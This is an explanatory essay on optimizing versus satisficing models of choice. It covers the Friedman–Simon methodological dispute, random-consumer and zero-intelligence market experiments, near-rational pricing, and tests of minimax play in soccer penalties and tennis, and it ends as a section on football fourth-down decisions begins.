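# Satisficing versus optimization: when limited computation changes how an agent should be modelled

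## Friedman's argument, Simon's reply and what would decide between them

Optimization and satisficing are two models of how an agent chooses. An agent is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, firm, animal or machine. An agent that optimizes (or "maximizes") chooses the alternative with the highest value of all those available. An agent that satisfices examines alternatives one after another and takes the first that is good enough. Standard economic theory uses the optimizing model. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman published the best-known defence of it, arguing that economists may treat people and firms as if they optimized, provided that the predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand. Herbert Simon thought that real agents have neither the knowledge nor the computing power to optimize, and that a model that leaves this out will often predict the wrong behaviour.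 He proposed satisficing instead.

### One seller, two models

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon used the example of a person selling a house. Suppose three days remain and one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $21,000. The seller must answer each offer before seeing the next, and must accept whatever comes on the third day.

An optimizing seller reasons backward from the last day. The third day brings $16,000 on average, so only an offer of $21,000 is worth taking on the second day. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth a third of $21,000 plus two thirds of $16,000, or about $17,670, so the seller should also hold out for $21,000 on the first day. This plan would average about $18,780 a house over many sales. Simon derived the general rule in an appendix, showing that the lowest price worth accepting on any day equals the price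 the seller can expect if he refuses today and chooses optimally from tomorrow on.

A satisficing seller decides that $15,000 is enough and accepts the first offer of at least that much. He does no calculation and gets about $17,780 on average.

Both sellers refuse $12,000 on the first day and both accept $21,000. They respond differently only to an offer of $15,000. Choosing the wrong model would put an estimate of the average sale price off by about 5 percent, which may be accurate enough for a tax office but not for a buyer negotiating with the seller.

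This seller's aspiration level, the value an alternative must reach for a satisficer to accept it, is $15,000. Satisficing is one form of bounded rationality, which means goal-directed choice by an agent with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Limits on knowledge differ from limits on computation. The optimizing seller needs the odds of every future offer. A real seller does not have these odds, but with them could do the calculation above in a few minutes. A chess player has all the information, knowing the rules and seeing the whole board, but faces too many possible continuations to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways.

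### Friedman's three arguments

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) was answering economists who had asked businessmen how they made decisions. In the theory, a firm expands each line of business until the cost of one more unit (marginal cost) equals the revenue from it (marginal revenue). A businessman may well say that he prices at average cost, and one critic, R. A. Lester, thought it utterly impractical for the manager of a complicated plant even to attempt the marginal calculation. Friedman did not dispute this, but he held that it was the wrong evidence and gave three independent arguments.

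One of Friedman's arguments is about how to test a theory. He held that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the class of phenomena the economist wants to explain. In his view, the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test, because every theory leaves out nearly everything. A complete account of the wheat market would have to include the traders' eye colour and the chemistry of the soil. A critic who demands more realism will ask for the traders' costs but not their eye colour, because costs affect what happens in the market. The only way to find that out is to compare predictions made with and without costs, so the critic relies on prediction too. Friedman compared testing a theory by interviewing businessmen to asking octogenarians for the secret of long life. He thought the test should be how firms behave in the market, and whether a rival theory predicts that behaviour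 better.

This is the source of the as-if assumption, that agents behave as though they optimized, whether or not they carry out the calculation. Friedman illustrates it with the leaves on a tree. Suppose that each leaf sat where it would catch the most sunlight, given its neighbours, as if it knew the physics and could move at will. Leaves should then be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, and the difference should be smaller or absent on the northern slope of a hill. This agrees with experience, and the fact that leaves don't deliberate is no objection. Leaves grow where sunlight reaches them, and this passive process produces the same arrangement as deliberate placement would.

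Friedman's example of the billiard player gives a reason to expect the assumption to hold for some people. He supposed that one could predict an expert's shots very well by assuming that the expert knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, judged the angles accurately by eye and calculated instantly. The expert does none of this, but he would not be an expert unless he could get nearly the result that the formulas give. The same reasoning applies to anyone who had to get near the best result to be in the sample. It gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold for a beginner, or for an expert at a problem where nobody gets near the best result. Friedman also reported no actual shots; he thought it reasonable to suppose that the predictions would be excellent.

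Competition is the filter for firms. A firm may decide by habit, chance or any other method. When its choices happen to match those of a well-informed maximizer, it prospers and gains resources to expand. Otherwise, it loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding more. Eventually, the surviving firms behave roughly like maximizers, however their managers make decisions.

That is a claim about what competition does over time, and it can be false. A firm that makes some profit can survive without making the greatest possible profit, unless its rivals come close to doing so. In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans raised the related objection that anyone who rests the theory on selection owes an account of how the selection works. Mäki endorses this objection in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*. Friedman put more weight on the countless applications of the maximizing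 hypothesis that had not contradicted it. He admitted that this record is scattered and extremely hard to document, so a sceptic in 1953 had little to check.

### The ball and the feather

Friedman can accept that the as-if assumption fails in some cases. His model case is the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², where s is the distance in feet, t the time in seconds and g about 32. By the formula, a compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after two seconds, and the true time is very close to that. Physicists derive the formula for a vacuum, while air at sea level presses with about 15 pounds on every square inch. That is close enough to zero for the ball but not for a feather, for which the formula gives badly wrong times. The pressure alone is not enough to predict where the formula will work. A ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet starts its fall in much lower pressure than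 the ball on the roof, yet the formula is less accurate for it, because it reaches its top speed well before it hits the ground.

Friedman wrote that the important problem is to "specify the circumstances under which the formula works", or more exactly how large its errors are in various circumstances. He counted this specification as part of the hypothesis. On this reading, "firms maximize their returns" is incomplete without a statement of which questions it applies to and within what margin of error. He offered two standards for an acceptable error. One is the accuracy of a rival theory that is equally acceptable on other grounds. The other, for cases where a better theory exists but costs more to use, is whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra cost.

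Friedman applied this to the cigarette industry. To predict how a lasting rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he would treat the companies as perfect competitors, firms that sell an identical product and have no influence over its price. The same assumption fails for price control during the Second World War. Costs must have risen, so perfect competitors held to the old price would have cut output. Instead, the companies mostly kept to the legal maximum price and produced substantially more, presumably because each wanted to protect its market share and brand. The assumption of perfect competition failed here, but a company that protects its brand may well be maximizing its returns over a longer period. Still, a model that assumes maximization can likewise be good for one question about an industry and bad for another.

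### Simon's alternative

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his doubts to a dispute over a playground budget. In 1934 and 1935 he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, where the school board and the city's public works department managed the facilities together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims and not to be competing for territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. Simon's economics books suggested that they should shift money until the last dollar did as much good on one side as on the other, but they could not do this because nobody knew how much good a dollar did on either. Each administrator judged the budget by the part of the goal he could see. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space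 in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

The episode is good evidence about how the two men made their decision. It is weaker evidence about the result, because without a measure of the benefit, nobody could show that the split they reached was far from the best one. Later work gave the idea a testable prediction. In 1958 Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, compared how executives had interpreted the same business case. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. A model in which everyone grasps the whole situation does not predict that difference.

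Simon listed what the classical model requires of an agent. The agent must know every alternative open to it and know, or be able to compute, what will follow from each. It must also be certain how it values those results, now and in the future, and be able to compare them on one scale, however unlike they are. Simon found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices that are at all complex. He conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, so people might still choose well without conscious calculation, as Friedman's billiard player does. Simon (1953) is a draft of the paper under the same title, written in the year of Friedman's essay. The paper proposes a different model more than it replies to Friedman.

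An optimizer chooses the alternative a with the highest value V(a), which seems to require evaluating every alternative. A satisficer examines alternatives in whatever order they turn up and stops at the first for which V(a) ≥ k, where k is its aspiration level. When a choice involves several goals that are hard to compare, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job, each goal has its own aspiration level. The satisficer takes the first job that meets all of them (V₁(a) ≥ k₁, V₂(a) ≥ k₂ and so on), so it doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

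The aspiration level moves with experience. It rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search that keeps failing eventually makes something acceptable. An agent can also respond to failure by widening the set of alternatives it considers, and the more persistent the agent, the more it relies on this instead of lowering its sights. The house seller, on this account, starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts a little at a time until he accepts one, without ever calculating odds. (Whether that is merely optimization with the cost of looking counted in is a separate dispute.)

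How well such a crude rule works depends on the environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. In a 1956 paper on the subject, Simon argued that an organism with several needs only has to find a path through its environment that satisfies each need at some level, rather than the best path. He also tried a version of the method on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play for each position. He reported how much work this saved but did not report how good the moves were.

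To predict choices, the satisficing model needs two things it does not specify. The first is the order in which the agent examines the alternatives. If several pass the test, the choice depends on this order, and Simon said that he had no theory of it. (The problem does not arise with house offers, because the buyers arrive in a definite sequence.) The second is the aspiration level. An observer who can set it after seeing the choice can explain any choice. Friedman had made much the same complaint about R. A. Gordon, an economist who proposed that businessmen price on average cost and aim at satisfactory profits, but who then allowed that they depart from this to meet competition or to exploit a sellers' market. Friedman asked what kind of evidence could contradict that. A satisficing model avoids this objection only if someone fixes the aspiration level, or the rule by which it changes,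 before looking at the choices.

### Simon's reply to Friedman

By 1978 Simon was answering Friedman by name. He conceded that economists would have to judge their theory by its predictions about whole markets if they could not observe decisions. But researchers can record a person's decision-making second by second, or sit in a company while people there make a decision. The optimizing theory makes specific predictions about what they will see, and their observations can show those predictions to be wrong.

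This does not answer Friedman directly, because he would ask what the theory is for. A manager's muddled reasoning may not matter to an economist who wants to predict the price of wheat, but it is nearly the whole subject when the question is how a city will divide its playground budget. Mäki points out that nobody tests an assumption "directly". Someone who watches managers also derives a prediction and compares it with data, so the two camps differ over which data to consult.

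They also differ over simplicity. Friedman called a theory simpler if one needs to know less beforehand to get a prediction from it. The optimizing model is usually simpler by that measure, and Simon found it strikingly beautiful because it lets an economist predict behaviour from the shape of the environment alone. But Occam's razor, the rule that a theory should make no more assumptions than it needs, also counts against the optimizing theory, which takes fewer words to state but assumes far more about the human mind. Simon concluded that simplicity should decide only between theories that make identical predictions. He added that economists who insist that businessmen maximize are satisficers when they evaluate their own theories.

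Simon argued that maximization and its rivals make the same predictions about many of the facts that economists cite in favour of maximization. Demand curves slope downward, for example, but Gary Becker had shown that they would do so under many other decision rules. Simon thought that in some cases a rival theory did better. For example, the salaries of top executives grow with the logarithm of company size. A simple behavioural model derives this from one assumption, a customary ratio between a manager's pay and that of his immediate subordinates, while the derivation from profit maximization needs special assumptions about how managerial ability is distributed. Simon granted that establishing the general point would take a much longer review.

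Simon's strongest evidence concerns choices under uncertainty, because it challenges the as-if assumption itself. Economists had supposed that people maximize subjective expected utility: they weight the value of each outcome by how probable they think it is, add up the results, and choose the option with the largest total. People seemed to do so in very simple experiments, but small complications produced wide departures. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people in some circumstances gave far too little weight to what they already knew, and in others barely responded to new evidence. Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found equally large departures in decisions about whether to buy flood insurance. The as-if assumption does not require people to do these calculations, but Simon argued that they do not even behave as if they had. The assumption therefore fails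 Friedman's own test, at least where the purpose is to predict what individuals choose.

In his last word on the matter, Simon borrowed Friedman's physics example and pointed out that the law for bodies falling in a vacuum cannot predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses. Friedman would have agreed, since he had said the same of a feather, but the two men reasoned in opposite directions. Friedman wrote that the vacuum assumption is false for a feather because the formula fails. Simon objected that the formula gives a good approximation in exactly those conditions where the assumption is not wildly unrealistic. The difference matters mainly for a new case, before any results are in. Simon can then treat an agent's inability to do the calculation as a warning, whereas Friedman has to rely mainly on the record in similar cases, though he did allow assumptions some value as indirect evidence.

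Simon also expected classical theory to have trouble with decisions under uncertainty and with markets in which a few firms try to outguess one another. He thought a patched-up version might do well enough in a stable economy not too far from competitive equilibrium. For policy, he recommended repeating the analysis with different assumptions about how agents decide, and being cautious about any conclusion that changed.

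Scholars still dispute how to read Friedman's essay. The standard reading is instrumentalist, meaning that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true, and Lawrence Boland defended the essay on those terms in 1979. Mäki finds a partly inconsistent mixture of positions, from which a reader can also build a realist version. In that version, a false assumption such as the vacuum stands for the true claim that air resistance is too weak to matter in the case at hand. He thinks the vacuum is a poor analogy for the maximizing firm, since assuming a vacuum takes a force out of the model while assuming maximization puts the main force in. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, rejects both the instrumentalist and the realist reading. He traces the essay to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately one-sided concepts such as the perfectly competitive firm,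 which Friedman had studied in Frank Knight's seminar at Chicago in the 1930s. Mäki's point about the vacuum bears most on the dispute with Simon. If maximization is the main force in the theory and real agents do not maximize, then a successful prediction needs some other explanation, such as practice or competition, which operate only in some places.

Friedman and Simon agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want predictions compared with behaviour, and both think that a theory gives way only to a better one; Simon quoted the political saying that "you can't beat something with nothing". That leaves three questions to put to any case:

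- What does the economist, or whoever uses the model, want to predict: a market price, an average over many agents, or a single choice by one of them?
- How far off is the optimizing model on that quantity, and is the error large enough to matter for the purpose?
- Does a model with limits, its aspiration level or computing budget fixed beforehand, come closer on the same data?

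## Markets with random buyers and sellers

Assuming that agents optimize should cause the least error in a market, where economists usually want to predict a price or an average quantity rather than the behavior of any one trader. A few economists have tested this by replacing the optimizers with consumers or computer programs that choose at random, and several of the standard predictions still held.

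### Random shoppers

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked what would happen to demand if consumers did not maximize anything. In his model each consumer spends a fixed income on two goods. The combinations that exactly use up the income form the budget line. Becker's consumer picks a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely, whereas an optimizer would pick the point he likes best.

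Suppose each consumer has an income of 100 and one of the goods costs 1. A consumer can buy anything from 0 to 100 units of it, so a large group of random consumers buys 50 units each on average. If the price rises to 2, the same income buys at most 50 units, and the average falls to 25. The average falls because the higher price puts the largest purchases out of reach, even though no consumer has weighed the good against anything else.

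In Peck (2006), consumers who on average spend a share s of their income I on a good with price p buy sI/p units on average, which falls as p rises. Becker's rule makes s one half, but the shares can follow any other distribution whose average lies strictly between 0 and 1 and does not change with the price. The formula is also the demand of a maximizer with "Cobb-Douglas" preferences, who always spends the same share of income on each good. The averages pass the usual consistency test for a maximizer, so nobody could detect the randomness from them.

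Individual purchases could reveal random choice. A textbook consumer who spends half his budget on a good buys exactly 50 units when the price is 1, while a random consumer's purchase differs from that by 25 units on average. If the price doubles and the random consumer chooses again, he has a one in four chance of buying more than before. So the optimizing model gets the average right but is nearly useless for predicting a single purchase.

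The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really eliminated rationality. According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009), part of his complaint was that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Becker's argument explains how purchases respond to a price but not how the price comes about.

### Random traders

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let random traders set the prices too. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) says the work began with a course on program trading that he designed at Carnegie Mellon after the 1987 stock market crash. His students found it difficult to write programs to trade against one another and asked him for a program to compete with, so he and Gode wrote a one-line trading rule.

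The market was a double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet or cross. Each buyer knows what a unit is worth to him, and each seller knows what it costs her, but nobody knows the others' values or costs. Economic theory predicts trade at the equilibrium price, where buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. In the classroom market the equilibrium price was between $82 and $86, and the student traders' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

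Under the one-line rule, a buyer's program bids a random amount between zero and the unit's value, and a seller's program asks a random amount between the unit's cost and $200. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory and do not learn, but they never propose a trade at a loss.

Gode and Sunder published the full experiment in 1993. They ran five markets with different supply and demand, each with 12 traders, and compared three kinds of trader: business students, random traders with the ban on losses, and random traders without it, who could name any price from 1 to 200. They measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains from trade as a share of the maximum possible. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the students and the random traders with the ban both reached close to 99 percent. Without the ban, efficiency was at most about 90 percent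 and prices did not settle. Gode and Sunder were convinced the 99 percent came from a bug and spent months looking for one.

The ban on losses doesn't explain the result by itself. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three buyers with the highest values buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs. But the buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on. Nobody would lose, yet the total gain would be only 5, an efficiency of 33 percent.

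The auction makes this bad pairing unlikely because the highest bid and the lowest ask take priority. If the buyer who values the unit at 10 and the buyer who values it at 2 each bid once, at random up to their own valuation, the first outbids the second nine times out of ten. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers therefore tend to trade early and leave. As they leave, the range of possible prices narrows, so the last trades of the period are near the equilibrium price.

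Random bidding also has a minimum efficiency. Consider one unit that costs nothing to supply, one buyer who values it at 1 and a large crowd of buyers who value it at a lower amount, v. The crowd's highest random bid is almost v, so someone in the crowd wins with probability v, and the value lost is then 1 − v. The expected loss is v(1 − v), which is at most a quarter, so efficiency is at least 75 percent. The expected loss is small when v is low because the crowd seldom wins, and small when v is high because the two values are close. Sunder gives the same minimum of 75 percent for an auction where bids are binding and the highest one wins, and 81 percent when sellers also call out prices. If the unit went to a random buyer instead, efficiency could be close to zero.

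Sunder also reports simulated markets in assets of uncertain value, where some traders judged the odds by rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. These markets reached the same equilibrium as markets of profit maximizers who handled the odds correctly. Simon had used such biases as evidence against the as-if assumption. They do count against it as a description of individuals, but they need not change the market price.

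### Where the random traders fail

Models with random traders predict price much less well than efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric, and that one can calculate the gap in advance. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explains that a trade needs a bid and an ask that cross, so the likely prices are those where the range of random bids overlaps the range of random asks. The average price is close to equilibrium when this overlap is symmetric around the equilibrium price, but not when it is lopsided. Cliff reports that replications of the experiment confirmed this.

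In an extreme case, ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 100, and five buyers each value a unit at 200. The equilibrium price is 100, because at any higher price ten sellers would be competing for five buyers. But random sellers ask between 100 and 200, so every trade takes place at 100 or more and the average price is well above 100. The market is still fully efficient once all five buyers have bought, since every trade gains 100 no matter who makes it. The random model therefore correctly predicts that the goods reach the right people, but it is badly misleading about what the buyers pay.

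Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, go further and argue that prices in the random markets do not converge at all. Within a trading period, the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Gode and Sunder had counted prices as converging because the last trades of a period come close to equilibrium, but the next period begins with the same wild swings, since random traders have no memory. When people trade, prices stay close to equilibrium from one period to the next.

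A little learning removes most of the difference. Cliff and Bruten gave each trader a profit margin that it raises or lowers after seeing the latest bids, asks and trades, and the results came much closer to the human data. In a model that Gjerstad and Shachat favour, traders use recent trades to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, and choose the price with the highest expected gain. The model's standard deviation was 1.74, almost the human figure. Its traders do some maximizing, but they use a rough estimate and don't try to outguess the other traders.

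Critics also dispute whether the ban on losses is a market rule or a decision by the trader. Gode and Sunder called it "market discipline", arguing that a trader who lost money could not settle his accounts. But Gjerstad and Shachat point out that a market can only stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has. It cannot stop a buyer with $500 from bidding $120 for something worth $80 to him, because nobody else knows that it is worth $80. The buyer has to decide not to make that bid, and Tubaro likewise concludes that these traders have more than zero intelligence.

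This objection seems right, and Sunder himself grants the traders "the judgment to avoid losses". It weakens the claim that the market alone produces the efficiency, but it doesn't mean the traders have to be modelled as optimizers. A trader who will take any price that avoids a loss is close to Simon's satisficer, with an aspiration level of zero profit. That level was fixed before anyone saw the data, so this is a fair test of a model with limits. The model matches the optimizing model on efficiency but does worse on price.

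A later study, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, replicated the 1993 experiment and found that the results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules. The high efficiency is therefore evidence more about a particular kind of auction than about markets in general.

Random traders match laboratory markets better than the standard theory does on at least one question, the effect of a price ceiling set above the equilibrium price. Suppose the equilibrium price is $84 and a regulator forbids trades above $100. In theory this changes nothing, because nobody needed to trade above $100, but in laboratory markets it does affect prices. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders reproduce many of these effects, and Ladley counts five out of seven. A ceiling cuts off the highest asking prices,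 which affects prices while the market is still settling but not if the ceiling is introduced afterwards. Sunder suggests using the random model for the early part of trading and the equilibrium model for where the market ends up.

Neither model helps much in predicting which trader will make money. At the Santa Fe Institute, Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) ran tournaments in which very different trading programs competed in a double auction. Prices typically converged and the markets were nearly 100 percent efficient, but some programs did better than others, and a simple rule of thumb beat more complex ones. As Cliff describes it, the winning program waited until the best bid and ask were close together, or the period was nearly over, and then took the deal if it was profitable enough. It relied on other programs to do the bargaining and did poorly against copies of itself.

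### What the results are evidence for

These results support Friedman's side. Economists wanted to predict how demand responds to a price, or whether a market gets goods to the people who value them most, and those predictions held even when buyers and sellers did not maximize at all. For this reason, Becker's model became one of the standard supports for the as-if assumption. Sunder similarly thinks that economists who assume maximization and psychologists who find that people do not maximize may both be right, because market institutions make up for the limits of the people in them.

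Simon drew the opposite conclusion to Becker. If optimizers and random shoppers both buy less when the price rises, then a century of evidence that demand falls as price rises can't show which kind of shopper produced it. Friedman relied on a long record of successful applications, but any success that random choice would also have produced has to be excluded from that record.

Simon found the same problem with production functions, formulas that relate a firm's or an industry's output to its labour and capital. When economists fit one common type of formula to data, the weight on labour is about equal to labour's share of the value of output, as it should be if firms maximize profit. But the same match appears if the data follow only the accounting rule that the value of output equals the cost of labour plus the cost of capital. He argued that nothing yet observed in aggregate data required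 maximization to explain it.

The two readings are compatible. One can often predict the aggregate without knowing how people choose, as Friedman's side argues, but then a successful prediction is not evidence of how they choose, as Simon argues. A model that predicts the aggregate well can still give wrong answers when used for another purpose. For example, economists often use the demand curve for a good to estimate how much consumers benefit from it, which assumes that people buy what they value. Becker's random shoppers have the same demand curve as textbook consumers, but we can't infer what they value from their purchases.

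Data on individuals can separate the two models. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on individual demand that used Becker's random consumer as the alternative to the maximizer. This comparison is sensible because an optimizing model should predict a person's purchases better than chance before anyone accepts it as a description of that person.

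### Small errors that do not cancel

Random shoppers make large mistakes that cancel out when averaged. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described the reverse case, in which each agent loses almost nothing from its mistake but the mistakes together still change the aggregate. They called such behaviour "near-rational".

Suppose a firm's profit is 100 minus the squared distance between its price and the best price. If its price is off by 0.1, it loses 0.1² = 0.01, or one hundredth of one percent of its profit. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Small pricing errors reduce profit very little because profit is nearly flat around its highest point.

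Firms' pricing errors move the average price more when they go in the same direction. If a thousand firms each miss the best price by 0.1, and each is independently and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average will typically be off by about 0.003. If instead the best price rises by 0.1 for every firm and none of them changes its price, the average is off by 0.1, however many firms there are. Akerlof and Yellen applied this to changes in the money supply. Firms that are slow to adjust their wages and prices lose very little, but together they can substantially change output and employment.

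This is a problem for Friedman's argument from competition. A firm that earns 99.99 when its rival earns 100 is in no danger of going out of business, and its manager has little reason to look for the mistake. Competition can therefore remove firms whose prices are far from the best one, while a small error that firms share can persist indefinitely.

The argument requires a profit curve that is flat at the top, so it applies to firms with some control over their own prices, such as the owner of a well-known brand. It does not apply to a wheat farmer, who sells nothing if he asks slightly more than the market price. An economist who knows a firm's aspiration level can use a satisficing model to predict when the firm will change its price. For example, a firm that leaves its price alone as long as profit stays above 99.9 will tolerate a pricing error of up to about 0.32.

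## Professional sport: penalty kicks and fourth downs

Professional sport keeps detailed records of what experts do, whereas Friedman never recorded a billiard player's shots. Professional players have practised for most of their lives and have a great deal to gain from winning, so if anyone behaves as if they optimized, they should. Economists have tested this on penalty kicks in soccer, where the optimizing model predicted behaviour very well, and on coaches' fourth-down decisions in American football, where it predicted behaviour badly for decades.

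### Penalty kicks

In a penalty kick, one player shoots from 12 yards with only the goalkeeper to beat. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper can't wait to see where it is going, and both players have to pick a side at the same moment. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Each kicker has a strong side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. The percentage of kicks that scored depended on whether the goalkeeper guessed correctly:

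| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weak side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weak side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kick to the strong side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

(Palacios-Huerta counted the few kicks down the middle as kicks to the strong side, because players told him that they found the two equally natural.)

A kicker who always chose his strong side would soon meet goalkeepers who always dived there, and he would score only 70 percent of the time. He does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Game theorists predict these probabilities by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response, meaning that it gives him the highest payoff he can get against the others' strategies. When one player's gain is the other's loss, as it is here, economists also call equilibrium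 play "minimax", because each player minimizes the highest payoff his opponent can get.

Suppose the goalkeeper dives to the weak side with probability g. If one side then gave the kicker a better chance of scoring, he would always shoot there, and the goalkeeper would have to change his plan. In equilibrium the two sides must therefore be equally good for the kicker:

58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g)

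This gives g = 25.05/59.66, or 42.0 percent. The kicker's own probability k of shooting to the weak side must likewise leave the goalkeeper with nothing to gain from favouring one side:

58.30k + 92.91(1 − k) = 94.97k + 69.92(1 − k)

Here k = 22.99/59.66, or 38.5 percent. When both play this way, the kicker scores 79.6 percent of the time.

Goalkeepers actually chose the weak side 42.3 percent of the time, and kickers chose it 40.0 percent of the time. A model in which both tossed a coin would have missed by about 8 and 10 percentage points. The gap between the predicted and actual shares hardly matters to the players either. A goalkeeper who knew that kickers shot to the weak side 40.0 percent of the time, rather than the predicted 38.5, could lower their scoring rate by only half a percentage point.

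Those are averages over many players, and the previous section showed that averages can look optimal when individuals are not. Palacios-Huerta therefore also tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each faced at least 30 penalties. A player who chooses sides optimally should have the same success rate on both. At the 5 percent significance level, about two of the 42 players would be expected to fail this test by chance even if all of them were playing optimally, and three failed.

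This is weaker evidence about any one player than it sounds. One kicker scored on 93 percent of his shots to the weak side and 69 percent of those to the strong side, but he took only 40 penalties, so the test could not rule out luck. The joint test on all the players is more informative. If every kicker had split his shots evenly, the test on the goalkeepers' success rates would have had a 92 percent chance of detecting it, and the test on the kickers would have had a 70 percent chance of detecting goalkeepers who all split their dives evenly.

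The theory also requires each choice to be independent of earlier ones, since an opponent could exploit a pattern. When psychologists ask people to produce a random sequence, they usually switch too often, because long runs of the same choice don't look random to them. Palacios-Huerta counted how often each player switched sides and found a significant pattern in only two of the 42 players, again what chance would produce. Most of these players took part in no more than 15 to 20 penalties a season, against changing opponents, so they may have forgotten their last few choices. He got the same result for penalty shootouts, where the kicks follow one another quickly. But a kicker normally shoots only once in a shootout, so this result is mainly evidence about goalkeepers.

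### Tennis serves and the laboratory

Tennis is a harder test of randomness because a server makes the same choice dozens of times in a match against the same opponent. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) used tapes of ten important matches to record whether each first serve went left or right. They treated each server on each side of the court as a separate game, which made 40 games. The server's chance of winning the point differed significantly between left and right in only one game, while theory predicts about two by chance. But the servers switched direction more often than random choice would be likely to produce (p = 0.001 for the 40 games together).

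If a tennis server wins equally often when serving to either side, that is evidence about the receiver, who has to guess each side often enough to make the server indifferent. Testing the server in the same way requires comparing the receiver's win rates across guesses, which Walker and Wooders could not do because they could not see what the receiver was guessing. Palacios-Huerta could test both players in penalty kicks because a goalkeeper's dive is visible.

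Later studies of tennis have produced conflicting results. Hsu, Huang and Tang added women's and junior matches in a comment also titled *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, and did not find the excessive switching. They had reported earlier, in *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* (2004), that simple rules needing little information outperformed the minimax hypothesis for a significant number of top players, and that juniors tended to use simpler rules than adults.

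*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) studied ten of the best servers in men's tennis, separating points on which the server risked losing his service game, such as break points, from the rest. With all points pooled, it mostly failed to reject minimax, as earlier work had. With the points separated, it rejected minimax for the group and, at the 5 percent level, for six of the ten players. On ordinary points, when serving from the left side of the court, John Isner won 72 percent of the time serving wide and 65 percent serving down the middle. Yet he served down the middle more often on those points and favoured the wide serve only under pressure. This may be sensible if opponents would get used to the wide serve, but it violates the standard model's assumption that every point is the same game, and it makes his serve more predictable to a well-prepared opponent. The study describes how John McEnroe,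 in the 1980 Wimbledon final, saved his wide serve for the big points until Björn Borg began moving across before McEnroe had hit the ball.

For the best male players, the optimizing model predicts overall win rates well but can be wrong about where the next important serve will go. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) rejected the model for professional baseball and American football.

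Ordinary people do much worse in the laboratory. Walker and Wooders applied their tests to an experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of subjects played a simple card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Ten of the 50 subjects had significantly unequal win rates, and 15 played non-random sequences. Chance alone would produce two or three of each. *Nash at Wimbledon* attributes such failures to students not having the experience, time or incentive to learn to play well.

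Researchers disagree about whether professionals would do better in the same experiments. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij gave soccer players O'Neill's card game and a laboratory version of the penalty kick, and reported in *Experientia Docet* (2008) that the players carried their skill over. But *Minimax Under Pressure* lists a 2010 laboratory study of professionals, by Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley, among the evidence against minimax. The answer affects how widely economists can apply the as-if assumption. If players have learned to be unpredictable in general, the model should also work for them in games they have never seen, but if they have only learned to take penalties, it has to be tested on each new task.

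### The fourth down

In American football, the team with the ball has four plays, called downs, to advance ten yards, and gets four more if it succeeds. If it is still short after three, the coach must choose how to use the fourth. He can "go for it" with an ordinary play, but if this fails, the opponents take the ball where the play ended. He can punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponents start further back. If the team is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between two posts that scores 3 points. Carrying the ball over the goal line is a touchdown, worth 6 points plus a kick that almost always adds a seventh.

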